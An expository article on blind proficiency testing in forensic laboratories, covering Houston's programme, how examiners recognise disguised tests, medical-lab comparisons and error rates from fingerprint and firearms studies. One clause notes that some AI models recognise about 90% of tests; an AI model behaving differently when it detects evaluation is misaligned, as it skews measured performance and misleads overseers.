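For DNA tests, the staff use their own saliva or buy samples of body fluids. Every sample that Hundl and colleagues describe came from a single person, so such tests would not show whether an analyst can interpret a mixture of several people's DNA. The old police laboratory misinterpreted such a mixture in the Josiah Sutton case.

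### Keeping mock evidence out of national databases

A made-up case that reached a national database could connect a real person or gun with a crime that never happened. Houston has a different safeguard for each kind of evidence, and each safeguard leaves part of the work untested.

The center fingerprints everyone it hires and registers the prints in the state and federal databases, so a search there could return the real name of an employee who had left a test print. To avoid this, the division invents burglaries and car thefts, never murders, because the center's rules limit searches for property and non-violent crimes to the local database. As a result, the tests cannot show how examiners deal with a candidate from a database of many millions, or whether they work differently when the crime is serious.

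DNA analysts must compare every unknown profile with an internal file of profiles from staff members and purchased samples, which stops a test profile before it can enter CODIS, the national DNA database. The center had asked for a way to run tests through CODIS but had not obtained one when *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* was published. Its hidden DNA cases end once the analyst has interpreted the profile.

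Cartridge cases are harder to submit as hidden tests because the Houston police scan them into the national ballistics network before the laboratory receives them. Accounts differ on how the center handles this. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma*, the test items went through the scanner too, and the section manager chose guns with no history in the network to prevent false links. Neuman and colleagues (2022) state that the test items bypass the scanner and that staff only package them as if the police had scanned them. Neither method tests whether anyone would find a true link between two shootings.

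### How many cases, and what they cost

By 2018 the center wanted hidden tests to equal 5% of the cases that each section completed in an average month of the previous year. The managers thought this few enough not to overload the sections, but enough to produce error rates eventually. Hundl and colleagues give these targets and costs for 2018:

| Section | Hidden cases per month (target) | Supplies for hidden cases, 2018 | Purchased declared tests, 2018 |
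|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and toxicology | 14 | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Drugs | 30 | $165 | $3,060 |
| DNA and body fluids | 10 | $0 | $8,262 |
| Latent prints: development | 3 | $20 (both print tasks) | $6,060 (both print tasks) |
| Latent prints: comparison | 10 | | |
| Firearms | 1 | $0 | $2,245 |
| Digital devices | 1 | $378 | $2,490 |
| Audio and video | 1 | $221 | $4,125 |

The center did not reach all of these targets. At the target of 10 cases a month, the DNA section would have received 120 in 2018 alone, but it received only 36 between October 2016 and the end of 2018. The drug section received 291 in three years, fewer than its target for one year.

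The same percentage also tests some examiners far more often than others. Ten print comparisons a month, shared among ten examiners, give each examiner about one test a month. One firearms case a month, shared among the 11 examiners who worked in the section between 2015 and 2021, gives each about one test a year. At that rate, a weak firearms examiner could go unnoticed for a long time.

Supplies for the hidden cases, including some miscellaneous items, cost about $30,000 in 2018, and the declared tests cost about $28,000. Blood tubes made up 96% of the supply spending. The division buys them in bulk, so its spending varies from year to year. The first 400 tubes cost about $16,000 in 2015 and lasted through 2016, when the toxicology programme spent only $122.

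These figures leave out wages. Five members of the quality division work on the programme for several hours a week, and one of them does most of the work. Hundl and colleagues conclude that a laboratory needs at least two full-time employees for such a programme. Examiners also spend time on the tests, roughly 5% of a section's time if 5% of its cases are tests. For a laboratory with a backlog, this lost time may well be a greater burden than the price of the supplies.

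### Programmes outside Houston

A laboratory can also let outsiders make the cases. In 2015 and 2016, the Central Unit of the Dutch National Police took part in a trial in which firearms examiners at the Netherlands Forensic Institute received 21 made-up comparisons of cartridge cases among 779 real cases. Outsiders have less reason than a section's own manager to make the tests easy. But they know less about what the laboratory usually receives, and the examiners recognised three of the 21 as tests. An outside body would need examiners to report regularly how they had spotted its cases, and would have to adapt the cases to each laboratory.

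In a small programme in Ontario, police and fire investigators submit mock evidence to the government laboratory, and its quality staff pass the results on to the analysts and their supervisors. Military drug-testing laboratories in the United States have used hidden samples since the 1980s, but no journal has published the results. Federal guidelines require the laboratories that test government employees for drugs to run blind tests.

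Blood and urine suit such large programmes because a vendor can fill hundreds of identical tubes, whereas nobody can reproduce the same smudged print on hundreds of crowbars. The FBI researchers behind the best-known black-box study of fingerprint examiners thought that hiding physical evidence in the casework of many laboratories would be "complex to the point of infeasibility". They also expected the results to be hard to combine, because laboratories follow different procedures and receive different kinds of cases.

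A national project on DNA testing met similar doubts. Joseph Peterson and colleagues used 15 made-up cases to find out whether outsiders could run blind tests of the country's DNA laboratories, and reported in 2003 that it could be done. But the panel that reviewed the project advised the government to put off a national programme.

### Why most laboratories still do without

The share of US forensic laboratories with blind tests had fallen to 10% by 2009 and was still 10% in 2014, the latest year for which Mejia and colleagues give a figure. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (2023) counted 423 laboratories. If the share has not changed, about 40 of them use blind tests.

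Mejia and colleagues held a meeting in Pittsburgh in 2018 to find out what made hidden tests hard for laboratories to adopt. Managers came from seven laboratory systems, ranging from a single laboratory with fewer than 50 employees to a group of seven laboratories with more than 200. One obstacle was the expense, because accreditation requires declared tests and hidden tests must be added to them. Peter Stout, Houston's director, estimated that his laboratory spent as much on hidden tests as on declared ones, and most laboratories cannot double their testing budget at once. Assigning two full-time employees to the work would also be hard for a laboratory with fewer than 50.

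Houston also benefits from working mainly for one police force. The laboratory in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives evidence from more than 100 agencies. Its quality staff would have to choose one or more of them as partners and learn how each packages evidence and fills in forms. Another risk is that an officer may tell a friend in the laboratory that a case is special. Someone also has to make sure that the report on an invented suspect never reaches a prosecutor, without telling too many people about the test.

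The managers agreed that blind testing would not happen without support from someone senior. Most state and local laboratories answer to the police, and the managers found it harder to argue for blind tests in those laboratories than in ones led by a scientist. Scientists lead the laboratories in Houston and Allegheny County.

The risk of disclosure in court may deter laboratories from blind testing more than cost does, because a court can order a laboratory to hand over its test results. Declared tests carry less of this risk. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, note that firearms examiners often cite their perfect scores on the commercial tests as proof of their skill. Examiners with perfect scores have little reason to want a harder test.

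Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the worry is reasonable. In a 2019 experiment that Mejia and colleagues cite, people's estimates of how likely a defendant was to have left the fingerprints at a crime scene depended on the examiner's test results. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020) had people read a trial transcript in which an examiner gave the main evidence. Participants convicted less often when the examiner had poor test results than when nobody mentioned the results, but good results did not lead to more convictions. In a second experiment, cross-examination by a defence lawyer did further damage to the examiner with poor results. A laboratory that cared only about persuading juries would therefore do better not to collect the results. For the courts, however, the findings support hidden tests, because jurors seem to give less weight to an examiner who has done badly.

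Houston publishes its results on its website, though many of the managers in Pittsburgh doubted that they could do the same. Houston's analysts say the tests help them in court because they can cite the results as evidence of their accuracy. Those results were good, however, and a laboratory that is about to start testing cannot be sure that its own will be.

Examiners have resisted less than some scholars predicted. Brett Gardner and colleagues surveyed 338 latent print examiners, most of whom had no strong opinion about blind tests. Examiners whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favourably. Using the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to adopt them. In Houston, the quality division explained the programme in advance, promised to treat a failed test like any other quality problem, and held a blind tasting of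 chocolate chip cookies to put people at ease.

The Houston programme was still running in 2026, when Stout described in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* how the quality division was trying to make bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall. The center has also tried to help other laboratories start programmes. In 2018 it gave several laboratories blood tubes for their own trials, and Neuman (2023), in *Blind Testing and Blind Verification in Firearms*, offered a workshop for firearms examiners who wanted to plan a programme. Laboratories could reduce costs further by sharing test materials. The managers in Pittsburgh thought that changing the accreditation rules would do more, because a director who had to run hidden tests to keep the laboratory accredited would have a much stronger case for the money.

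## What happens when examiners recognise a test

A hidden test works only while the examiner takes it for a real case, and experienced examiners can sometimes tell. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center completed 901 cases in its programme, and its analysts recognised 51 of them as tests, Hundl and colleagues report. The 901 include 40 blind verifications in the firearms section. Examiners knew about these, so there was nothing for them to recognise. Without them, the recognition rate rises slightly, from 5.7% to 5.9%. It differed widely between sections:

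| Section | Hidden tests completed | Recognised | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Latent prints: development | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Latent prints: comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Digital devices | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All sections | 861 | 51 | 5.9% |

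Some of these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Three out of 25 in firearms is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The gap between drugs and print comparison rests on far more cases and is too wide to be chance. Drug analysts see the local street drugs every day, and the first test samples did not look like them. A card with a lifted print gives the examiner fewer clues that the case is a test.

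### What gave the tests away

Many of the clues were in the paperwork and packaging. Some toxicology forms were in handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing more messily or with the other hand. Once, several blood kits with consecutive police case numbers arrived together and ended up in the same batch. Packages also stood out when they differed from the police property room's usual ones, and the staff had to go back and study how the property room prepared them.

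In the drug section, two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample at the same time. They compared their infrared spectra, found them almost identical, and realised the sample was a test. Supervisors now give such samples to analysts who do not sit together.

Firearms examiners recognised tests when they noticed a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection or bullets that looked "too clean". One examiner suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar" when she fired it. She had never handled that gun before, so the count of recognised tests includes at least one that an examiner guessed correctly for a mistaken reason.

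The people who develop latent prints found some prints "too good". They also received a crowbar with prints where nobody using it would put their hands. Examiners recognised only one print comparison as a test, for a different reason. Someone had requested a full comparison after the database search, and the quality division had fetched the item from the property room itself, so the division's name was on the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence.

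The effect of recognising a test also depends on when the examiner recognises it. The drug analysts already had their spectra when they realised, so there was little left for them to do differently. An examiner who notices a clean bullet before the comparison can take extra care throughout it. Hundl and colleagues count both as recognised, which probably overstates how many of the 51 results recognition could have affected.

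Having to imitate officers' mistakes so closely led the Houston managers to conclude that errors in packaging and labelling real evidence happen "far too often".

Local habits also gave away one of the 15 made-up cases in the national DNA project (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001, *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*). The laboratories had agreed to be possible targets but did not know whether a test would come. At one of them, the person screening a sexual assault kit noticed small discrepancies in the collection times on the packages, and saw that the smears on the glass slides lacked the streaks usual in that area. A supervisor passed the case on without comment, so the test remained blind for the DNA analysts, who did not learn that it was a test until they had finished.

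In another case, the police officer who had agreed to submit the evidence told the laboratory's director about the plan. The organisers submitted the evidence anyway, with help from someone else in the police department. The laboratory's managers assumed that the organisers had given up and gone to another laboratory, so the test stayed hidden.

### Paying examiners to report a test

If an examiner recognises a test and keeps quiet, the laboratory wrongly counts the result as blind and repeats the mistake that gave the test away. Houston therefore gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly reports a test, while anyone who reports a real case as a test pays $1. Either way, the examiner has to give reasons, and the quality division uses the correct reasons to improve later test cases.

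With these stakes, even a fairly weak suspicion is worth reporting. If the card were worth $5, for example, an analyst would gain on average by guessing whenever the chance of a test was better than one in six. Guessing at random would still lose money, because only about 5% of cases are tests. This suits a laboratory that wants to hear about every flaw in its test cases, since analysts who waited until they were certain would report far fewer.

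The drawback is that the reward gives analysts a reason to look for tests. Hundl and colleagues write that it created a "hyperawareness" of the programme among analysts. Some of the 51 tests might have gone unnoticed without the reward. The extra watchfulness may also improve real casework, but an analyst looking for signs of a test, such as neat handwriting, is not necessarily examining the print more carefully.

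Even with the reward, the 5.9% covers only the suspicions that analysts chose to report. Hundl and colleagues also don't say how many real cases analysts wrongly reported as tests, so it is hard to know how well the analysts could tell the two apart.

### The Dutch trial and its questionnaires

In the trial of 21 hidden cartridge-case comparisons at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, researchers asked examiners about every case they worked on. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues (2018) call the design "part-declared" in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, meaning that examiners know some cases may be tests but not which ones.

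The researchers announced the trial in a journal beforehand and committed themselves to publishing the results, good or bad. They told the examiners to expect an unknown number of tests, from any source, over an unstated period. With each case, real or not, came a form on which the examiner recorded whether he or she thought it was a test, and why. Leaving out the one examiner who had helped to plan the trial, the answers were:

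| Examiner's answer | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| It was a test | 3 | 8 |
| It was a real case | 7 | 382 |
| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

Kerkhoff and colleagues conclude that examiners could not distinguish 18 of the 21 tests from real cases. The examiners judged only seven of those 18 to be real. They were unsure about ten, and one form was missing or invalid. Such uncertainty was normal, since they were also unsure about nearly half of the real cases. Eight of the 11 cases they called tests were real. Their suspicions were still better than guesses, because they suspected 15% of the tests with valid answers and only 1% of the real cases.

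The organisers submitted eight of the 21 tests as cases from Bonaire and St. Maarten, Caribbean islands with constitutional ties to the Netherlands. Because St. Maarten pays the institute for its work, they also prepared a signed mock invoice, which staff who knew nothing of the trial approved. Examiners accepted seven of these eight tests as real because they did not believe that anyone would route a test through the Caribbean. They did not positively accept any of the other 13 as real. The disguise will not work at the institute again now that the researchers have published it, and Kerkhoff and colleagues suggest that other laboratories find their own or do not announce the tests at all.

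Examiners also explained why they thought real cases were real. The most common reason, given 90 times, was that the case had a victim. They also mentioned that the police had asked for DNA work as well, or that the case was already in the news. The tests imitated minor incidents, such as vandalism, with no victim and no suspect. So in much of their most serious work, the examiners were confident that nobody was testing them, and the trial cannot show whether they worked differently on those cases.

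A weakness of the forms is that some answers describe what examiners thought after they had reached a conclusion. The institute keeps the case details in a sealed envelope until then, and examiners often filled in the form after opening the envelope. In five of the eight real cases that they mistook for tests, the reason was an odd case description, which they had not seen while comparing the cartridge cases.

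More tellingly, all three tests that the examiners recognised contained cartridge cases from different pistols of the same type. This is unusual in real casework, but test makers want it because an examiner can make a false identification only if the items come from different guns. Two of the three tests also contained unusual brands of ammunition. Twelve of the 21 tests involved more than one pistol, and the examiners recognised none of the other nine.

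Leaving out the recognised tests removes proportionally more of the evidence about false positives. The researchers lose nine of their 22 conclusions about cartridge cases from different guns, but only five of their 31 about cartridge cases from the same gun. A laboratory could send mostly test cases involving a single gun to avoid suspicion, but it would then need many more tests to learn about false positives.

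### Declared and blind samples in medical laboratories

Recognising a test does harm only if it changes how examiners work. The best evidence on this comes from laboratories that test blood and urine, because a researcher can divide one sample and submit part as a test and part as a routine sample. Peterson and Gaensslen reviewed studies from these laboratories.

LaMotte and colleagues (1977) analysed two trials of drug testing, from 1973 and 1975. Each laboratory received a set of declared test samples and, at the same time, an identical set sent through hospital administrators or doctors and disguised as ordinary patients' samples. Wherever the researchers could compare the two sets, the laboratories detected a larger share of the drugs in the declared samples. Hundl and colleagues add that both false positives and false negatives were more frequent in the blind samples.

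*Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) covers surveys that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, ran between 1978 and 1980 on drugs of abuse, the monitoring of medicines, routine blood chemistry and lead in blood. According to Peterson and Gaensslen, scores on the blind samples were 27 percentage points below the laboratories' average on samples sent openly by post. Every laboratory's blind performance was unacceptable by the survey's standard. This comparison is looser than LaMotte's because the open scores were a running average from earlier rounds, not results on identical samples.

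Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) followed 13 laboratories that tested urine for drugs. From 1973 to 1981, each received 100 blind samples a year. The laboratories gave fewer correct answers and missed more drugs in the blind samples than in declared tests from 1979 to 1981. Over those years their methods advanced, but their blind results did not improve significantly. Mason (1981), using CDC data from 1973 to 1980, found that 36% to 60% of the blind answers were correct, compared with 100% in declared tests.

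Most of these studies draw on the same few government programmes, so they confirm one another less strongly than their number suggests. Carelessness is also just one possible explanation. When a request did not name a particular test, a laboratory could choose a cheaper, less sensitive one and miss a drug that it would have found in a declared sample.

Researchers have documented laboratories giving declared test samples special treatment that patients' samples did not get. Some laboratories analysed the test samples several times, gave them to a chosen analyst, ran them straight after calibrating the instrument, or waited until the equipment was working at its best. Boone and two colleagues found evidence of collusion on declared tests among doctors' office laboratories in one small area.

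### Smaller differences in later studies

From the late 1980s, most comparisons found a much smaller difference between blind and declared tests. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) reported a trial with 50 commercial laboratories in which the blind samples still produced more apparent false negatives, though the organisers had considerable difficulty carrying out the blind part. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry tested its subscribers' laboratories on five drugs with declared samples, then repeated the exercise blind two years later in response to criticism. Accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 97%, but the false negative rate roughly tripled, from 0.8% to 2.36%, while the false positive rate fell from 0.05% to zero.

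In HIV testing, the US Army's laboratories were right on 99.6% of 1,098 blind samples and on all the declared ones. Schalla and colleagues (1996) used the cleanest design, dividing each of 6,967 specimens and sending the same laboratory one part as a patient's sample and another as a declared test. The laboratories got 14 specimens wrong only in the blind version, nine only in the declared version, and two in both. The difference between 14 and nine could easily be due to chance.

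Peterson and Gaensslen attribute the narrower gap to better technology and higher laboratory standards. But an average can hide a few bad laboratories. Reilly and colleagues (1996) sent 22 laboratories declared and blind samples of blood from cows and goats that had eaten lead salts. Most did about equally well on both, but six scored above 80% on the declared samples and below 80% on the blind ones, so they would have passed a declared test. For two of the six, the difference was more than 35 points.

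It is uncertain how far this applies to fingerprints and firearms. A machine measures HIV antibodies the same way whatever the technician believes, but a fingerprint examiner's result depends on how long the examiner looks and how much agreement he or she requires, so extra effort could change it more. There seems to be no comparable study in which the same examiners compare the same prints in both declared and hidden tests.

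Fingerprint examiners have also given little direct testimony about what they do differently when they know they are being tested. Neuman and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that analysts may behave differently in proficiency tests than in casework. In *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, Gardner and Neuman (2023) asked examiners what they thought of hidden tests but did not ask how they treated declared ones.

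Examiners who recognise a test are most likely to take extra care, but awareness could also make some results worse. An examiner who knows that declared tests usually have a definite answer has a reason to avoid "inconclusive". He might give a definite but wrong answer about a smudged print that he might decline to identify in casework.

### Where the 46% figure comes from

Both main papers on the Houston programme state that blind testing can reduce error rates by up to 46%. Hundl and colleagues attribute the figure to a "recent analysis of proficiency testing", and Neuman and colleagues repeat it in similar terms. A reader would assume that someone had counted errors in forensic laboratories with and without blind tests.

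The figure comes from *An experimental study of blind proficiency tests in forensic science* (2011), for which Cowan and Koppl paid people to play a game in a university laboratory. Players called "senders" stood in for forensic laboratories and reported information to "receivers", who stood in for a judge or jury. The experimenters created bias by paying more for some inaccurate reports than for accurate ones. To simulate blind proficiency tests, they then audited senders at random and fined those whose reports were inaccurate.

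In one version of Cowan and Koppl's experiment, a sender gained 25 cents from an inaccurate report that nobody audited and lost $5.25 if an audit caught it. The chance of an audit was 10%, so an inaccurate report lost the sender an average of 30 cents (0.9 × $0.25 − 0.1 × $5.25). With other payoffs, an inaccurate report gained the sender an average of 15 cents despite the audits. Cowan and Koppl found that the penalty had to be large relative to the payoff to reduce errors. The audits cut senders' errors by up to 46%, depending on the strength of the bias, and receivers' errors by up to 26%.

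The 46% that Cowan and Koppl measured reflects how people respond when a false report is no longer profitable. The closest forensic parallel is an analyst who shades or invents results, as Yvonne Woods did in Colorado. An examiner who honestly misreads a smudged print gains nothing by it, and a fine would not make the print clearer. Houston also treats a failed test as a quality problem to fix, which is a much milder threat than losing many times the possible gain.

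Cowan and Koppl used the game to ask whether the threat of a hidden check makes people report more accurately in general, while LaMotte and Boone asked in the medical studies whether hidden samples expose errors that declared ones miss. Hidden tests could do both, so a laboratory that started using them might see its measured error rate rise while its actual error rate fell.

### How recognition changes a measured error rate

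If examiners do better on tests that they recognise, those results pull the measured error rate down. The size of the effect depends on the recognition rate, *d*:

observed error = *d* × (error on recognised tests) + (1 − *d*) × (error on unrecognised tests)

Suppose examiners make mistakes in 5% of the tests they take for real cases, and none in the tests they recognise. If they recognise 6% of tests (*d* = 6%), about Houston's rate, then out of 1,000 tests they recognise 60 and get them all right. They get 47 of the other 940 wrong, so the observed error rate is 4.7%, close enough to the true 5% for most purposes.

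If *d* is 90%, which is far above Houston's rate but which some AI models reach, only 100 of the 1,000 tests go unrecognised. Examiners get five of those wrong, so the observed error rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. A programme with this recognition rate is little better than declared testing, and it may do more harm because people will trust results they believe to be blind.

The assumption that examiners make no errors on tests they recognise is extreme. With the false negative rates from the clinical chemists' two exercises, 0.8% for declared samples and 2.36% for blind ones, the observed rate would be 2.27% at *d* = 6% and 0.96% at *d* = 90%. The distortion is smaller because the two error rates are closer together. If recognising a test did not affect examiners' work, it would not distort the observed rate even at *d* = 90%.

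Scoring recognised tests separately solves this problem, provided examiners report every test they recognise. In the first example, it leaves 47 errors in 940 unrecognised tests, which is the correct rate of 5%. Suppose instead that examiners report 60 of the 1,000 tests but recognise another 300 without saying so. They make 32 errors in the 640 tests that are truly hidden, but the laboratory divides 32 by 940 and gets 3.4%. Houston pays for reports for this reason. Asking about every case, as the Dutch did, is safer still.

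Removing the recognised tests also leaves fewer results to learn from. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 tests and examiners get one in 20 of the hidden tests wrong. If they recognise 90 tests, there is a 60% chance that the remaining ten contain no errors. If they recognise only six, that chance is below 1%.

The formula also treats each test as either recognised or not, whereas the Dutch examiners were unsure about half of their tests. An unsure examiner may take extra care, but would take the same care over a real case that raised the same doubt. So while a programme is running, doubt distorts the results less than certainty does, provided examiners are roughly as unsure about real cases as about tests.

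## Error rates measured when examiners know they are being studied

Every examiner in a black-box study knows they are being tested. American judges still rely heavily on these studies when assessing how often examiners make mistakes. The studies are also much larger than any blind testing programme, because researchers can post test items to examiners across the country without involving the police.

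### Two FBI studies of fingerprint examiners

After the Mayfield error, an FBI review committee recommended measuring how accurate fingerprint examiners are. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large study, of 169 examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Most had volunteered, though some employers encouraged or required their staff to take part. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints on a computer, drawn from a pool of 520 same-source and 224 different-source pairs. The researchers made the different-source pairs hard by using close non-matches from searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people.

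The main results cover latent prints that the examiner thought good enough to support an identification. Examiners wrongly identified six of 4,083 different-source pairs (0.1%) and wrongly excluded 450 of 5,969 same-source pairs (7.5%). About 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, although 65% of participants had said they knew of none in their own work since training.

The examiners who made the six false identifications rated only two of those comparisons as difficult, and in five cases a large majority of other examiners correctly excluded the same pair. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all six. A second examiner was more likely to repeat a false exclusion. If two examiners' mistakes were independent, both would wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.6% of the time (7.5% × 7.5%). Ulery and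 colleagues estimated a higher rate, 0.85%, because examiners made more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

The FBI has since replaced the database with a larger system that is better at finding look-alike prints. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, looked for a rise in false identifications and did not find one. They assigned each of 156 examiners 80 different-source and 20 same-source pairs. Examiners did not know this ratio, according to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The 14,224 responses divided as follows:

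| Response | 2,830 same-source responses | 11,394 different-source responses |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The false negative rates of 7.5% in the 2011 study and 4.2% in the later one have different denominators. The 4.2% is a share of all responses, including those in which the examiner judged the latent print to be of no value. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) reproduces the full counts from the 2011 study, which contain 611 false exclusions in 11,578 same-source responses. The 2011 rate calculated on the same basis as the later one is therefore 5.3%, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement comes from the change of denominator.

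### Why the Miami-Dade figure varies so much

The Miami-Dade police department in Florida ran a study of 109 examiners. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) reported 42 false identifications and a false positive rate of 3.0%. Other accounts give a rate of 4.2% or 0.7%. The rate depends on whether the denominator includes inconclusive answers and whether slips in recording an answer count as errors.

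Pacheco and colleagues counted inconclusive results in the denominator. Their 3.0% error rate implies about 1,400 comparisons in which the true source was absent (42 errors ÷ 0.03). PCAST, a council of presidential advisers, excluded inconclusive results, which reduced the denominator to 995. The council also gave a rate without 35 errors that looked clerical, though it thought removing errors after seeing the results was improper.

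| What the rate includes | False identifications | Comparisons | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, with inconclusives in the denominator | 42 | about 1,400 | 3.0% |
| All errors, without inconclusives | 42 | 995 | 4.2% |
| Without inconclusives or apparent clerical errors | 7 | 960 | 0.7% |

Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, list the 4.2% error rate beside results from other fingerprint studies. Dividing the 42 errors by all 4,536 comparisons gives 0.9%, but the true source was present in most of those comparisons.

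The error rate should include apparent clerical errors, because Pacheco and colleagues could not establish which errors were clerical, and a report that names the wrong person can mislead the police even if the mistake is clerical. A second examiner should catch most such mistakes, however. The researchers sent 17 of the 42 false identifications to other participants for verification, and none agreed with them. They sent the rest to participants who saw two earlier conclusions, and at least one error went uncaught.

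Even the 3.0% is not directly comparable with the FBI's 0.1%. In the Miami-Dade study, examiners compared each latent print with the fingerprints and palm prints of three people, which gave them many more chances to find a false match than a single pair would. As in the FBI study, difficulty did not explain the errors. Nobody made a false identification in the hardest group of comparisons, where examiners more often answered "inconclusive".

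### Bullets and cartridge cases

The largest recent firearms study was a joint project of the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in Iowa. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases, by 173 examiners in 41 states. In each, the examiner compared one questioned item with two items from a known gun. The questioned item came from that gun in about a third of the comparisons. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and many guns with parts made one after another on the same machinery. They also asked examiners not to discuss their conclusions or have anyone verify them.

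Examiners made false identifications in 0.7% of different-source bullet comparisons and 0.9% of different-source cartridge-case comparisons. The false negative rates were 2.9% for bullets and about 1.8% for cartridge cases. Inconclusive answers were far more common than errors. For bullets, examiners gave them in 65% of different-source comparisons and 20% of same-source comparisons. For cartridge cases, the rates were 51% and 24%.

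In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021), examiners could not fire the guns again, as they often can in casework, and some said this made it difficult to rule out a gun. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues suggest that examiners may be reluctant to rule out a gun they don't have, from habit or because of laboratory policy. About 7% of participants worked under policies against ruling out a gun on individual marks alone.

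In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases fired from guns that had already been in circulation. The examiners made five false identifications in 900 different-source comparisons (0.6%) and one false elimination in 911 same-source comparisons (0.1%). They were inconclusive on 36% of the different-source pairs and 6.5% of the same-source pairs. For same-source pairs, the inconclusive rate was 12% with a Beretta but less than 1% with a HiPoint, which leaves many more marks to compare.

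An earlier Ames study of 218 examiners, which Guyll and colleagues cite, had a false positive rate of 1.0% and an inconclusive rate of 34% for different-source pairs. Inconclusives are also common when examiners do not know they are being tested. They made up 40% of the results that Neuman and colleagues reported from Houston.

### A few examiners make most of the errors

One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 fingerprint study. The published rate of 0.2% corresponds to 18 to 28 errors, so this person made at least ten in roughly 80 different-source comparisons, an error rate above 10%. The other examiners together made at most 13, or about 0.1%. Without this person, the published rate would have been less than half as high, while a second participant with as many errors would have raised it by about half.

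No other examiner repeated any of the false identifications, so verification would have protected defendants from these errors, provided that the verifier worked independently. But another examiner repeated 15% of the false exclusions, so verification would have missed some of those.

The firearms errors clustered in the same way. Ten of the 173 examiners in the FBI and Ames study made all 20 of the false identifications of bullets. If all the examiners had been equally error-prone, about 19 of them would have made those 20 errors. Two examiners made four each, one in 18 comparisons and the other in 22. About 80% of the examiners made no error of any kind with bullets.

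Monson and colleagues used a statistical model in which each examiner has a separate error rate. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.4% for the average false positive rate with bullets, compared with 0.4% to 1.1% if all examiners are assumed to have the same rate. They caution that an individual examiner's rate may fall outside this interval. Making no false positives in the study is also weak evidence that an examiner's rate is low. Examiners judged an average of about 16 different-source bullet sets each, and someone with a true false positive rate of 1% would have an 85% chance of making none in 16 sets.

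Examiners also received different pairs, some harder than others. Luby and colleagues reanalysed the 2011 fingerprint data with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates a person's skill from the difficulty of the questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the examiner's proficiency and b is the difficulty of the pair. When the two are equal, the examiner has a 50% chance of being right. Luby and colleagues found substantial differences in estimated proficiency among examiners who all scored between 94% and 96%.

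Hendricks and Neumann also note that one examiner's answers tend to resemble each other, as do different examiners' answers to the same pair. The 17,121 responses therefore contain less information than 17,121 independent ones would. When Hendricks and Neumann allowed for this, the estimated error rates barely changed, but the uncertainty around them increased greatly.

### Three ways to score an inconclusive answer

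Inconclusives affect the published rates more than any of these statistical refinements. Researchers can leave them in the denominator without calling them errors, which has the same effect as counting them as correct. They can drop them, or they can count them as errors. The table applies each rule to the different-source comparisons:

| Study | False identifications | Inconclusive | Exclusions or eliminations | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives dropped | Inconclusives errors |
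|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, fingerprints | 6 | 455 | 3,622 | 0.15% | 0.17% | 11% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 | 323 | 572 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36% |

The way inconclusive answers are scored hardly changes the rate of false identifications for fingerprints, unless they count as errors. For bullets, counting them as errors raises the rate from under 1% to about two-thirds.

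Ulery and colleagues and Monson and colleagues count inconclusive answers as correct when calculating their main error rates. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, and so cannot make a false one. A damaged bullet may not carry enough marks to support a conclusion, and an examiner who recognises this is doing the job properly. Monson and colleagues cite work by Alex Biedermann and others that defends such answers with decision theory. For example, if a false identification is 100 times as bad as an inconclusive answer, an examiner should report an identification only when more than 99% sure, and otherwise answer "inconclusive".

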